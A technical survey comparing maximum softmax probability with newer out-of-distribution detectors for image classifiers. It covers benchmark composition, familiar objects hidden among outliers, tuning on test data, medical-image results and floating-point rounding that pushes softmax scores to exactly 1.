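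GEN has received less attention, but its results are more consistent. Like MSP, it is computed from the softmax probabilities. Together, Denipitiyage and colleagues and Xu and colleagues list GEN's results on all eight tests, and its AUROC is higher than MSP's on every one, by 0.2 to 1.0 points on near-OOD images and 0.6 to 4.5 points on far-OOD images. The two post-hoc methods that beat MSP on all eight tests both use softmax probabilities, and both have only small leads on near-OOD images, which are the hardest to detect.

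### RankOOD

Denipitiyage and colleagues observe that a classifier tends to rank the other classes in a typical order for each class it predicts. For a pickup, the classifier of dogs, cars and trucks should rank truck first, car second and dog last. An unfamiliar image might get logits of 10 for truck, 9 for dog and 0 for car. Its MSP is 0.73, the same as the pickup's, but dog wrongly ranks above car.

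RankOOD first works out the typical order for every class from correctly classified training images. It then trains a new classifier to respect these orders as well as the labels. The added loss is the negative logarithm of

$$P(\pi) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{z_{\pi(i)}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{z_{\pi(j)}}}$$

where $\pi(i)$ is the class that belongs in place $i$. The first factor is the ordinary softmax probability of the top class. Each later factor applies softmax again to the classes that are left. For the pickup, with logits 10, 9 and 0 in the right order, the product is 0.73. For the unfamiliar image it is less than 0.0001, because dog ranks so far above car. When scoring a new image, RankOOD compares its logits with typical values for the predicted class and adds a penalty for each class that is out of place.

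| | MSP, near-OOD | RankOOD, near-OOD | MSP, far-OOD | RankOOD, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% | 90.21% | 90.73% | 93.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% | 80.67% | 77.76% | 83.63% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% | 85.30% | 90.13% | 92.14% |

RankOOD beats MSP on all six tests, though on CIFAR-100 near-OOD images its lead of 0.40 points equals its own standard deviation. Its ImageNet-200 near-OOD result is more notable because it beats even Outlier Exposure. Denipitiyage and colleagues didn't test ImageNet-1K.

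Much of the improvement seems to come from the new training rather than the new score. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images for CIFAR-10, MSP had an FPR95 of 24.2% on the standard network and about 15% on the RankOOD network, a relative reduction of 37%. The full RankOOD score lowered it to 12.2%. The RankOOD networks were also trained for 300 to 500 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the standard networks in v1.5. Without a standard network trained for as long, it is hard to know how much of the gain is due to the ranking.

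*Mining the Shadows* (2026) connects this method with self-distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the class probabilities of an earlier network. It treats both as approximations of a single loss that averages over the possible class orders instead of fixing one.

### The gap to MSP in 2026

Papers in 2026 still use the v1.5 benchmarks and compare their methods with MSP. *AOE* (2026), which trains with outliers, reports the same MSP results on CIFAR as Zhang and colleagues did, and *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses all four benchmarks. Still, no detector performs best on every dataset. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that this is true of its method, and that several earlier detectors are strongly biased towards particular datasets.

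The table gives the highest AUROC on each test among the v1.5 results and the later papers on SCALE, NAC-UE and RankOOD, excluding data augmentation. NPOS is a variant of VOS and also trains with synthetic outliers.

| Test | MSP | Best post-hoc | Best retrained without collected outliers | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD, CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 90.6% (KNN) | 92.7% (RotPred) | 94.8% |
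| Near-OOD, CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 81.3% (GEN) | 80.9% (VOS) | 88.3% |
| Near-OOD, ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 83.7% (temperature scaling) | 85.3% (RankOOD) | 84.8% |
| Near-OOD, ImageNet-1K | 76.0% | 81.4% (SCALE) | 84.0% (ISH with SCALE) | Not tested |
| Far-OOD, CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 94.6% (NAC-UE) | 96.7% (LogitNorm) | 96.0% |
| Far-OOD, CIFAR-100 | 77.8% | 87.0% (NAC-UE) | 88.4% (RotPred) | 81.4% |
| Far-OOD, ImageNet-200 | 90.1% | 93.9% (ASH) | 94.5% (NPOS) | 89.0% |
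| Far-OOD, ImageNet-1K | 85.2% | 96.5% (SCALE) | 96.8% (ISH with SCALE) | Not tested |

On far-OOD images, the best post-hoc detector leads MSP by 4 to 11 points. On near-OOD images, the lead is about five points on ImageNet-1K and two to three on CIFAR-10, but only one point on CIFAR-100 and less than half a point on ImageNet-200. These leads somewhat overstate the newer detectors' advantage, because the best detector for each test is chosen after the results are known.

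The near-OOD lead on ImageNet-1K has more than doubled since v1.5, but it depends on the ResNet-50. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested SCALE on a Swin Transformer, where its average FPR95 over the five ImageNet-1K collections was 85.4%, worse than MSP's 57.9%. The paper's new detector, VNS, lowered the average to 39.2%. It also cut FPR95 on the two near-OOD collections, from 61.2% to 41.9% on NINCO and from 80.9% to 70.0% on SSB-hard.

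## How the choice of test images changes the ranking

With ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution data, KNN scored 80.8% on near-OOD images in the first version of OpenOOD, and MSP scored 69.3%. In v1.5, a year later, MSP ranked higher, with 76.0% to KNN's 71.1%. Both versions computed the scores on a ResNet-50, but they had no near-OOD images in common.

In the first version, Yang and colleagues used four collections as near-OOD images: Species and iNaturalist (both nature photographs), OpenImage-O (varied pictures), and ImageNet-O (2,000 images). Zhang and colleagues dropped Species and ImageNet-O, moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O to the far-OOD group, and used SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) mainly covers medical images but also includes the ImageNet tests, and its supplement gives the AUROC for each collection in v1.5.

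| Collection | Group in the first version | Group in v1.5 | MSP | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Not included | Near | 72.1% | 62.6% |
| NINCO | Not included | Near | 80.0% | 79.6% |
| iNaturalist | Near | Far | 88.4% | 86.4% |
| OpenImage-O | Near | Far | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Textures | Far | Far | 82.4% | 97.1% |

SSB-hard accounts for nearly all of KNN's deficit in v1.5. The two collections that changed groups can't explain KNN's earlier lead, because it does slightly worse than MSP on one and slightly better on the other. Most of that lead must have come from Species and ImageNet-O. If the first version weighted its four collections equally and scores on the two shared collections were about the same as in v1.5, then MSP averaged about 52% on Species and ImageNet-O, close to chance, while KNN averaged about 75%.

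### Images that MSP had already failed on

Hendrycks also helped build ImageNet-O. He and his colleagues took pictures from ImageNet classes outside the usual 1,000 and kept those that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of the 1,000. MSP therefore fails on these images, at least with that network.

Test images chosen because MSP missed them are useful for checking whether a newer network makes the same mistakes, but they make comparisons with other scores unfair to MSP. Suppose MSP and another detector each miss 200 of 1,000 unfamiliar images, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a test keeps only the 200 images that MSP missed, MSP catches none of them, while the other detector still catches about 160.

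Scores that use the same logits as MSP should benefit less from this selection, since they share many of its mistakes. The first version's results fit this. On near-OOD images, the maximum logit and the energy score beat MSP by about four points, while ViM and KNN, which also use the network's features, beat it by more than ten. Nine of the 12 other post-hoc detectors beat MSP on these images in the first version, compared with only six of 18 in v1.5.

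### Traces of resizing

CIFAR pictures are 32 pixels wide, so researchers shrink larger photographs before using them as outliers. Careless shrinking can leave jagged edges or specks that CIFAR pictures don't have. A detector that responds to these traces will do well whatever the photographs show.

ODIN beat MSP by 20 points on CIFAR-100 when tested on one of the two sets of shrunken images that Zhang and colleagues later excluded. In OpenOOD v1.5, ODIN's AUROC on CIFAR-100 is slightly lower than MSP's for near-OOD images (79.9% vs. 80.3%) and slightly higher for far-OOD images (79.3% vs. 77.8%). The two studies also used different networks, so the artifacts left by shrinking the images may explain only part of the change.

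### Familiar objects among the outliers

Yang and colleagues described all their ImageNet outlier collections as carefully cleaned of familiar classes. *ImageNet-OOD*, by William Yang, Byron Zhang and Olga Russakovsky, gives examples that the cleaning missed. ImageNet-O includes "pastry dough", although "dough" is one of the 1,000 familiar classes. Species includes a mushroom that belongs to the familiar class "agaric". A third benchmark treats "basin" as a new class, but many basin pictures look just like those of the familiar class "lakeside".

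Such pictures lower a good detector's measured score. If a share $c$ of the supposed outliers are really familiar, the measured result is

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-c)\,A + c\,H$$

where $A$ is the detector's AUROC on the genuine outliers and $H$ is its AUROC on the hidden familiar objects. For a detector that treats the hidden objects like any other familiar image, $H$ is 50%.

Familiar objects hidden among the outliers can also reverse a ranking. Suppose they make up a fifth of the outliers. A detector with an $A$ of 88% and an $H$ of 50% then has a measured score of 80.4%. Another detector is worse on genuine outliers, with an $A$ of 85%, but it tends to flag the hidden objects because their photographs come from a different source. If its $H$ is 70%, its measured score is 82.0%, and it appears to be the better detector.

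Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO in 2023 from images they checked by hand. Newer detectors keep part of their advantage over MSP on these images. The *OpenMIBOOD* supplement compares MSP with 23 other detectors on a ResNet-50, and 12 of them beat it on NINCO. SCALE has the largest lead, with 85.4% against 80.0% for MSP. But the NINCO photographs come from outside ImageNet, so they may differ from the training images in style as well as in class.

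### A new class without a new style

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built a dataset, also called ImageNet-OOD, to minimize differences in style. They took the images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K, because its designers had collected all the images the same way. They then had the difficult task of removing every image that showed an object from an ImageNet-1K class.

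ImageNet-21K arranges its classes in a tree, with general categories above specific ones. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky removed the 1,000 familiar classes and everything directly above or below them in the tree, since a class like "frozen dessert" can contain pictures of the familiar class "ice cream". They also removed every kind of organism, because the tree is unreliable there. For example, "herbivore" doesn't sit above "cattle". They then compared 13,831 pairs of related classes by eye and rejected classes that people can't easily tell apart, such as viola and violin. After about 26 hours of manual work, they had 31,807 images from 637 classes.

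Nine detectors were tested on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC against ImageNet-OOD and against OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from another source. ASH-B is a version of ASH that sets all surviving activations to the same value. Max-Cosine is a variant of the maximum logit that uses only the angle between the features and each class's weights.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | Lead over MSP | ImageNet-OOD | Lead over MSP |
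|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | | 79.8% | |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 3.3 | 80.5% | 0.7 |
| Energy | 87.6% | 3.0 | 79.9% | 0.1 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 1.2 | 80.7% | 0.9 |
| ViM | 88.9% | 4.3 | 79.8% | 0.0 |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 5.5 | 79.5% | −0.3 |
| ReAct | 82.7% | −1.9 | 63.4% | −16.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | −8.6 | 64.8% | −15.0 |
| KNN | 76.0% | −8.6 | 59.3% | −20.5 |

The largest leads over MSP on OpenImage-O nearly disappear on ImageNet-OOD. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky examined the images on which the detectors disagreed most with MSP and found that ViM tended to flag images that look like textures, while ASH-B tended to flag images containing text. OpenImage-O seems to have more such images, which would raise both detectors' scores whether or not they recognise new objects.

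The low scores of ReAct and KNN may be partly due to their settings. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used the settings that each detector's designers had recommended for ImageNet, which may not suit all 13 networks. On a ResNet-50 with tuned settings, ReAct reaches 91.9% on OpenImage-O and KNN reaches 87.0%. The shrinking leads are firmer evidence than these low scores, because each detector had the same settings and networks in both columns.

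ImageNet-OOD also has no new animals or plants, although many ImageNet-1K classes are animals. The finding doesn't extend to every later detector. SCALE, which came out too late to be included in this comparison, scores 77.3% on SSB-hard with a ResNet-50, compared with 72.1% for MSP. Like ImageNet-OOD, SSB-hard comes from ImageNet-21K, so a difference in source can't easily explain that lead.

### Untrained networks and a zoomed ostrich

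If a detector responds to style, it should flag a familiar object in an unfamiliar style more readily than a new object in a familiar style. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested this with ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 familiar classes. They split ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by how closely the images resembled their nearest ImageNet-1K photograph. They measured resemblance with a separate network trained without labels on other photographs.

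When the renditions in ImageNet-R and the new classes in ImageNet-OOD resembled the training images equally, the energy score, ViM and ReAct all flagged the renditions more readily. A straight line fitted to the energy results has an intercept about ten points of AUROC higher for ImageNet-R than for ImageNet-OOD. For MSP, the difference between the two lines was within the margin of error.

Another experiment used five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has no familiar classes, so a detector applied to it should score about 50% on any test. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they ranked blurred photographs as less familiar than ordinary ones, and noisy photographs and ImageNet-R renditions as more familiar. Blur and noise evidently change the scores even without training. The experiment doesn't show how much of a trained network's score comes from this effect,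 since training changes the features a lot.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky showed a trained ResNet-50 a photograph of an ostrich. The network labelled it correctly with nearly 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked it above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. When the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the network still gave the right label, with 98% confidence.

| Detector | Share of ImageNet-OOD pictures ranked below the zoomed ostrich |
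|---|---|
| MSP | 95.3% |
| Energy | 83.7% |
| ViM | 61.6% |
| ReAct | 61.4% |

### When blurred and restyled images must pass

In v1.5, Zhang and colleagues also included a full-spectrum test, in which detectors should accept familiar objects in any style. They kept the same outliers but added three sets of images to the familiar group: 10,000 photographs with blur, noise and other damage; all of ImageNet-R; and ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs of the same 1,000 classes.

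On ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than ten points, and that of MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. The renditions in ImageNet-R are a large part of the reason. According to the *OpenMIBOOD* supplement, MSP separates them from ordinary photographs with an AUROC of 80.5%, which is higher than its AUROC for the near-OOD outliers. MSP therefore tends to give a cartoon of a familiar object lower confidence than a photograph of an unfamiliar one.

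GradNorm and SHE, which had been behind MSP on the ordinary near-OOD test, came out slightly ahead. GradNorm scores an image by the size of the gradients it produces in the network, and SHE compares its features with the average features of the predicted class.

| Detector | Near-OOD, ordinary test | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 72.3% |
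| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 83.0% |

The near-OOD leads of 1.9 and 0.4 points come from a single classifier and are too small to mean much, but the far-OOD leads of about 11 points are substantial. MOS, a retraining method that groups similar classes and first decides which group an image belongs to, lost the least on near-OOD images, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. Training on images artificially altered with a technique called AugMix also helped, raising SHE to 69.7% and MSP to 63.1%.

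*ImageNet-OOD* reports a similar test, in which Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared new classes with sketches of familiar ones. All nine detectors scored below 50%, the level of chance, because they usually ranked the sketch as less familiar than the new object. MSP scored highest, at 46.4%, and ViM scored 31.8%. MSP was also the best of the nine on damaged photographs and on ImageNet-R.

The two sets of results are compatible because they cover different detectors. SHE was not among the nine, and Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tried GradNorm only in a side experiment without altered images, where it scored 73.8% on ImageNet-OOD and MSP scored 79.2%. So MSP tolerates changes of style better than many well-known detectors, but it isn't the most tolerant.

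Maximum softmax probability still rejects far too many correctly classified images to be usable. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested this by setting each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD and counting how many correctly classified images it also rejected.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs rejected | Damaged photographs rejected | ImageNet-R renditions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
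| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| KNN | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

At this threshold, MSP rejects more than half of the damaged photographs that the network still labels correctly.

### Medical images

Gutbrod and colleagues want medical detectors to flag changes in equipment as well as disease, because training data is scarce and a classifier may not work well on images from an unfamiliar scanner. Their three benchmarks combine 14 datasets, and they ran 24 post-hoc detectors on each benchmark.

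In the tissue benchmark, the classifier sorts small crops from tumour slides into dividing cells, lookalikes and neither. The near-OOD crops come from other types of tumour, some in dogs. In the surgery benchmark, the classifier identifies the instrument in a frame of a gallbladder operation, and the near-OOD frames show instruments it was not trained on, including robotic ones. In the third benchmark, the classifier distinguishes Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing in MRI scans of the brain. The near-OOD images are MRI scans of people with strokes or tumours, and CT scans.

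| Detector | Tissue | Surgery | Brain scans | Average near-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% |
| KNN | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.6% |
| SCALE | 55.7% | 39.0% | 84.3% | 59.7% |
| MSP | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% |
| Maximum logit | 56.6% | 40.2% | 49.5% | 48.7% |

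This nearly reverses the ImageNet ranking. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector, which scored 49.7% on ImageNet-1K near-OOD images in v1.5, comes first by a wide margin. SCALE, the best detector on ImageNet-1K, scores only a few points above MSP, which is barely better than chance.

On frames of robotic instruments operating on a pig's kidney, the surgery classifier's MSP had an AUROC of 34.6%, so reversing the score would have made a better detector. When the classifier labelled these frames "grasper", its average MSP was 94%, compared with 79% when it gave familiar frames the same label. The features of the robotic instruments clustered near those of the grasper, which seems to be the classifier's default label for instruments it doesn't recognise.

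Temperature scaling can't help on the brain scans because there are only two classes. MSP and its temperature-scaled version then depend only on the gap between the two logits, and both rise as it grows. They therefore rank the scans in the same order and get the same score, 53.5%.

Much of the feature-based detectors' advantage comes from detecting changes in equipment. Two of the tumour types in the tissue benchmark came from the same institution as the training slides, with the same scanner and staining. On these, the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector fell from about 99% or more to 71.5% and 73.8%. ViM scored 62.0% and 50.7%, close to MSP's 60.2% and 53.7%. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that only the multi-layer detector uses early layers, which respond to edges, shapes and colours and so easily pick up a new scanner or stain.

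The multi-layer detector keeps a clear lead even on those two tumour types. However, its layer weights were set using validation images that include near-OOD images from the same datasets as the test, and a hospital would rarely have such images.

There is a similar doubt about the brain scan results. ViM separated stroke scans from the training population with an AUROC of 98.2%, but it may have been detecting a different MRI machine more than the stroke. The stroke scans came from different sources than the training scans, and ViM also scored 97.6% on scans with familiar diagnoses from a machine that Gutbrod and colleagues had kept out of training.

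Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that features work better in medicine because medical images vary less than everyday photographs and the classifiers have fewer classes, but they did not test this. The familiar test sets are small, with 251, 427 and 181 images, and each benchmark uses a single trained classifier, so small differences in the table are unreliable. The gap of more than 25 points between ViM and MSP is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

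### Classifiers trained on one kind of image

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, studied eight classifiers, each trained on images from a single visual setting: colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite pictures, clothing, food, rocks, yoga poses or rubbish. They left about a third of each setting's classes out of training so that they could test new classes from the same setting separately from other kinds of images, such as digits, street scenes and chest X-rays. The table shows the average AUROC with a ResNet-50.

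| Detector | Images of another kind | New classes of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.0% | 73.0% |
| Energy | 81.7% | 72.9% |
| SCALE | 81.5% | 72.7% |
| KNN | 87.4% | 72.2% |
| ViM | 90.8% | 73.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 91.2% | 72.4% |

The feature-based detectors outperform MSP by six to ten points when the test images are of a different kind from the training images. When the test images show new classes of the same kind, all six detectors score within two points of one another. None is reliable on these images, because catching 95% of the new classes would mean wrongly flagging at least 70% of the images from familiar classes.

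Yang, Kar and colleagues attribute the failures to a loss of information during training. If every training image is a satellite picture, features that distinguish satellite pictures from other photographs don't help to predict the label, so the network has little reason to keep them. They measured the loss with the effective rank of the features:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big)$$

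where $q_i$ is the share of the features' total variance that lies along direction $i$. If the variance is spread evenly over five directions, the effective rank is 5. The colon classifier had six classes and 2,048 features, but their effective rank was only 5.2. Six of the eight datasets had an effective rank close to the number of classes.

Their theory predicts that distance-based and logit-based scores will both become insensitive to a change of image type. In the experiments, distance-based scores degraded much less than logit-based scores. One reason may be that the features kept some sensitivity to image type. In 38 of 40 training splits, unfamiliar images still had larger features than familiar ones, on average, in the directions that the classes don't use. ViM's residual measures this kind of signal, which has almost no effect on MSP.

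To restore the missing information, Yang, Kar and colleagues trained each classifier to imitate part of DINOv2, a large network that learned from varied images without labels. This raised the last-layer Mahalanobis detector to 95.6% on images of another kind and to 77.6% on new classes. It also raised MSP to 84.3% and 76.6%, respectively.

They also computed the Mahalanobis distance on DINOv2's features, without a classifier. It scored 99.6% on images of another kind but only 62.3% on new classes of the same kind, more than ten points below MSP on the ordinary classifier.

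## Tuning on test data and rounding errors in the baseline

Comparisons with MSP can be unfair even when the test images are carefully chosen. MSP has no settings to adjust, but most competing methods have at least one, and their designers sometimes chose the values using images from the test collections. Rounding can also put MSP at a disadvantage, because the largest softmax output is sometimes rounded to exactly 1, which erases the differences between confident predictions.

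### What leaks from the test outliers

ODIN has two settings, the temperature and the size of the pixel shift. Liang and colleagues tried all 210 combinations of ten temperatures and 21 shift sizes. For each OOD collection, they set aside 1,000 images, kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 on them, and tested it on the rest of that collection. The settings therefore varied between collections. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the shift was 0.0018 for shrunken photographs of scenes and 0.0038 for cropped ones. The temperature was 1,000 for photographs and 1 for noise.

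The detector couldn't memorise the test because no image was used for both tuning and testing, but tuning still reveals which collection the unfamiliar images will come from. Suppose a detector has two settings. One gives an AUROC of 95% on textures and 85% on scenes, and the other gives the reverse. Choosing the better setting for each collection gives an average of 95%. In real use, the operator must fix the setting before any image arrives, and either choice averages 90%. If MSP scores 92% on both collections, the new detector appears three points better than MSP in the test but would be two points worse in real use.

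A collection may also have quirks that make detection easier. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, found that the cropped images released with ODIN, which many later papers used, have a black frame two pixels wide. Removing the frame from the cropped scenes reduced ODIN's lead over MSP from 11.8 points to 9.4 with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100.

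*No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) reports that the best shift size varies with the outlier collection and even with the images sampled from it. An arbitrary shift size can make ODIN worse than MSP. When no outliers are available, the paper sets the shift to zero, which leaves only the temperature. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) instead chooses the shift size using only familiar images.

Lee and colleagues had already objected that tuning on outliers is often impossible in practice. Their full Mahalanobis detector needs a weight for every layer, and they argue that training images are enough to set these weights. Their method alters these images slightly to fool the classifier and uses the results in place of outliers. But Techapanurak and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide how large the alterations should be.

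### Tuning on one collection and testing on another

In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) proposed a test with three datasets. The first supplies the familiar images, the second supplies outliers for choosing the detector's settings and threshold, and the third supplies outliers for the final test. Half of the test images are familiar and half are unfamiliar, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

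They used seven image datasets and two kinds of random noise, and ran each method on all 308 compatible combinations of three of these sources. For comparison, they also ran the conventional test on 46 pairs, with tuning and test outliers from the same source.

A plain two-way classifier trained to separate familiar images from the tuning outliers showed the clearest leakage. It was almost perfect on the collections it had trained on, but it averaged 68% accuracy on a third. In general, the conventional test overstated accuracy most for the methods with the most freedom to fit the tuning outliers.

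ODIN still did best on the larger and more varied images, so leakage does not fully explain its advantage over MSP. But its average accuracy on those images was below 80%. Even a detector that compared an image's raw pixels with those of the nearest training image had a higher average accuracy than MSP over all the combinations, although its accuracy fell towards chance on larger images.

These accuracies are not comparable with AUROC, because here MSP has a threshold to tune. Suppose a classifier gives familiar images scores above 0.9, photographs of new objects 0.8, and noise 0.5. The AUROC is 100% against both kinds of outlier. But a threshold chosen using noise might be 0.7, which would accept every photograph of a new object and give an accuracy of 50%. Low accuracy can therefore mean that the score ranks images badly, or only that the threshold doesn't suit the new outliers.

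### How much of the lead survives

Techapanurak and colleagues repeated the three-collection test with AUROC, which needs no threshold. The table shows some of their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. "Own" means that they tuned the detector on images from the test collection. "Other" is the average result after tuning on each of the other collections in turn. (The paper's caption describes the "other" results as grouped by tuning collection, but the MSP figures show that the grouping is by test collection.)

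| Network and unfamiliar images | MSP | ODIN, own | ODIN, other | Mahalanobis, own | Mahalanobis, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, shrunken ImageNet photographs | 92.7% | 97.2% | 96.4% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| DenseNet, house numbers | 90.3% | 95.1% | 89.8% | 98.9% | 82.9% |
| DenseNet, food | 89.9% | 92.1% | 87.4% | 80.4% | 73.1% |
| Wide ResNet, shrunken ImageNet photographs | 89.2% | 90.6% | 89.4% | 99.2% | 97.0% |
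| Wide ResNet, house numbers | 94.4% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| Wide ResNet, food | 89.7% | 89.2% | 80.3% | 90.4% | 84.2% |

On house numbers with the DenseNet, both detectors beat MSP when their tuning data included house numbers, and neither did otherwise. Without house numbers in the tuning data, the Mahalanobis detector scored 16 points lower, and its results had a standard deviation of 28 points, so some tuning collections must have worked well and others very badly. With the Wide ResNet, it lost less than a point and stayed well ahead of MSP. On food, both detectors fell below MSP with both networks.

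Liang and colleagues had checked ODIN in a similar way, with better results. They tuned it on each of seven collections and tested it on all seven, and it had a lower FPR95 than MSP every time. Against shrunken ImageNet photographs, with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, MSP had an FPR95 of 40.7%, while ODIN had 7.5% when tuned on any of six collections and 14.9% when tuned on the seventh. They concluded that the choice of tuning images appears unimportant, but five of their collections were cropped or shrunken photographs and the other two were noise. Techapanurak and colleagues also used digits, clothing and food, so their tuning images were often much less like the test images.

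A detector with no settings to tune avoids the problem. Techapanurak and colleagues train the classifier to base each logit on the angle between the image's features and the class's weights, then use the cosine of the smallest angle as the score. On house numbers, this score reached an AUROC of 99.1% with the DenseNet and 99.5% with the Wide ResNet. Classification accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-100.

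Even this method involved choices that outliers may have influenced. Techapanurak and colleagues left the last layer out of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, because detection worked better that way. They show that this raised AUROC from 95.2% to 97.7% on one of their own test collections.

### Tuning in 2026

OpenOOD v1.5 tunes detectors on unfamiliar images from two of its own test collections. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that the ranking of detectors can change depending on which collection is used for tuning.

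They propose tuning with the training data alone. They leave some classes out, train a new classifier on the rest, and treat the missing classes as unfamiliar. After repeating this with different classes left out, they choose the settings that work best on average and apply them to the original classifier. For CIFAR-10, this takes 50 extra training runs.

The table compares their results with those from OpenOOD's own tuning images. VRA and PLF reshape a network's features much as ReAct does, but VRA has three settings and PLF has seven, while ReAct, ASH and KNN have one each.

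| Test | Detector | OpenOOD's tuning images | Training data alone | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD, CIFAR-10 | KNN | 90.6% | 90.5% | 88.0% |
| Near-OOD, CIFAR-10 | ASH | 75.3% | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Near-OOD, ImageNet-1K | ASH | 78.2% | 78.2% | 76.0% |
| Near-OOD, ImageNet-1K | VRA | 77.8% | 75.3% | 76.0% |
| Far-OOD, ImageNet-1K | ASH | 95.7% | 95.3% | 85.2% |
| Far-OOD, ImageNet-1K | ReAct | 93.7% | 92.6% | 85.2% |
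| Far-OOD, ImageNet-1K | PLF | 95.3% | 91.9% | 85.2% |

The large leads on ImageNet-1K far-OOD images remain, and ASH's barely changes. KNN also keeps its lead on CIFAR-10. The detectors with more settings lose more on ImageNet-1K, and VRA drops just below MSP on near-OOD images.

Tuning on artificial outliers is riskier than tuning on left-out classes. When Mondal and colleagues tuned KNN on images of random noise, its AUROC on ImageNet-1K against nature photographs was 63.8%. When they used left-out classes, it was 86.0%.

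Some researchers still tune on the test outliers. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) studies images with artefacts, such as ink marks on photographs of skin. For each type of artefact, it reports every method with the settings that scored highest on that type. This shows the best a method could achieve, but the comparison favours methods with many settings over MSP.

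### When softmax returns exactly 1

Neural networks usually use 32-bit numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits. A 16-bit number has 11 and a 64-bit number has 53. The MSP equals $1/(1+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the sum of $e^{-(z_k - z_j)}$ over every class $j$ other than the top class $k$. With $p$ significant digits, the computer rounds $1+\delta$ to 1 whenever $\delta$ is below $2^{-p}$, and the computed MSP is then exactly 1. If only one other class contributes noticeably to $\delta$, this happens when the top logit exceeds that class's logit by more than $p \ln 2$, which is about 7.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 16.6 in 32-bit and 36.7 in 64-bit.

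Two images with leads of 18 and 25 have true MSPs of about 0.99999998 and 0.99999999999, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds both to 1. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018), which concerns images altered to fool a classifier, proves that raising the top logit has no further effect once its softmax output has rounded to 1. The maximum logit and the energy score are not capped at 1, so this rounding puts only MSP at a disadvantage.

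AUROC counts a tied pair as half. Suppose two familiar images have leads of 25 and 20, and two unfamiliar ones have leads of 18 and 5. With exact arithmetic, the familiar image scores higher in all four pairs, so AUROC is 100%. In 32-bit arithmetic, the images with leads of 25, 20 and 18 all score 1, so two of the four pairs become ties and AUROC falls to 75%.

### The effect on a vision transformer

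Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, 2022) noticed the problem when they stored logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space and MSP performed much worse. They then found that even 32 bits were not always enough. They compared small convolutional networks with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table shows how well MSP separated correct answers from wrong ones on familiar test images.

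| Network and dataset | Scores rounded to 1 (32-bit) | AUROC, 16-bit | AUROC, 32-bit | AUROC, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 69.3% | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| Transformer, ImageNet photographs in 13 classes | 52.6% | 72.7% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| Transformer, house numbers | 47.2% | 68.8% | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 30.3% | 79.3% | 90.1% | 90.3% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 92.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
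| Convolutional, house numbers | 17.3% | 89.6% | 92.8% | 92.9% |

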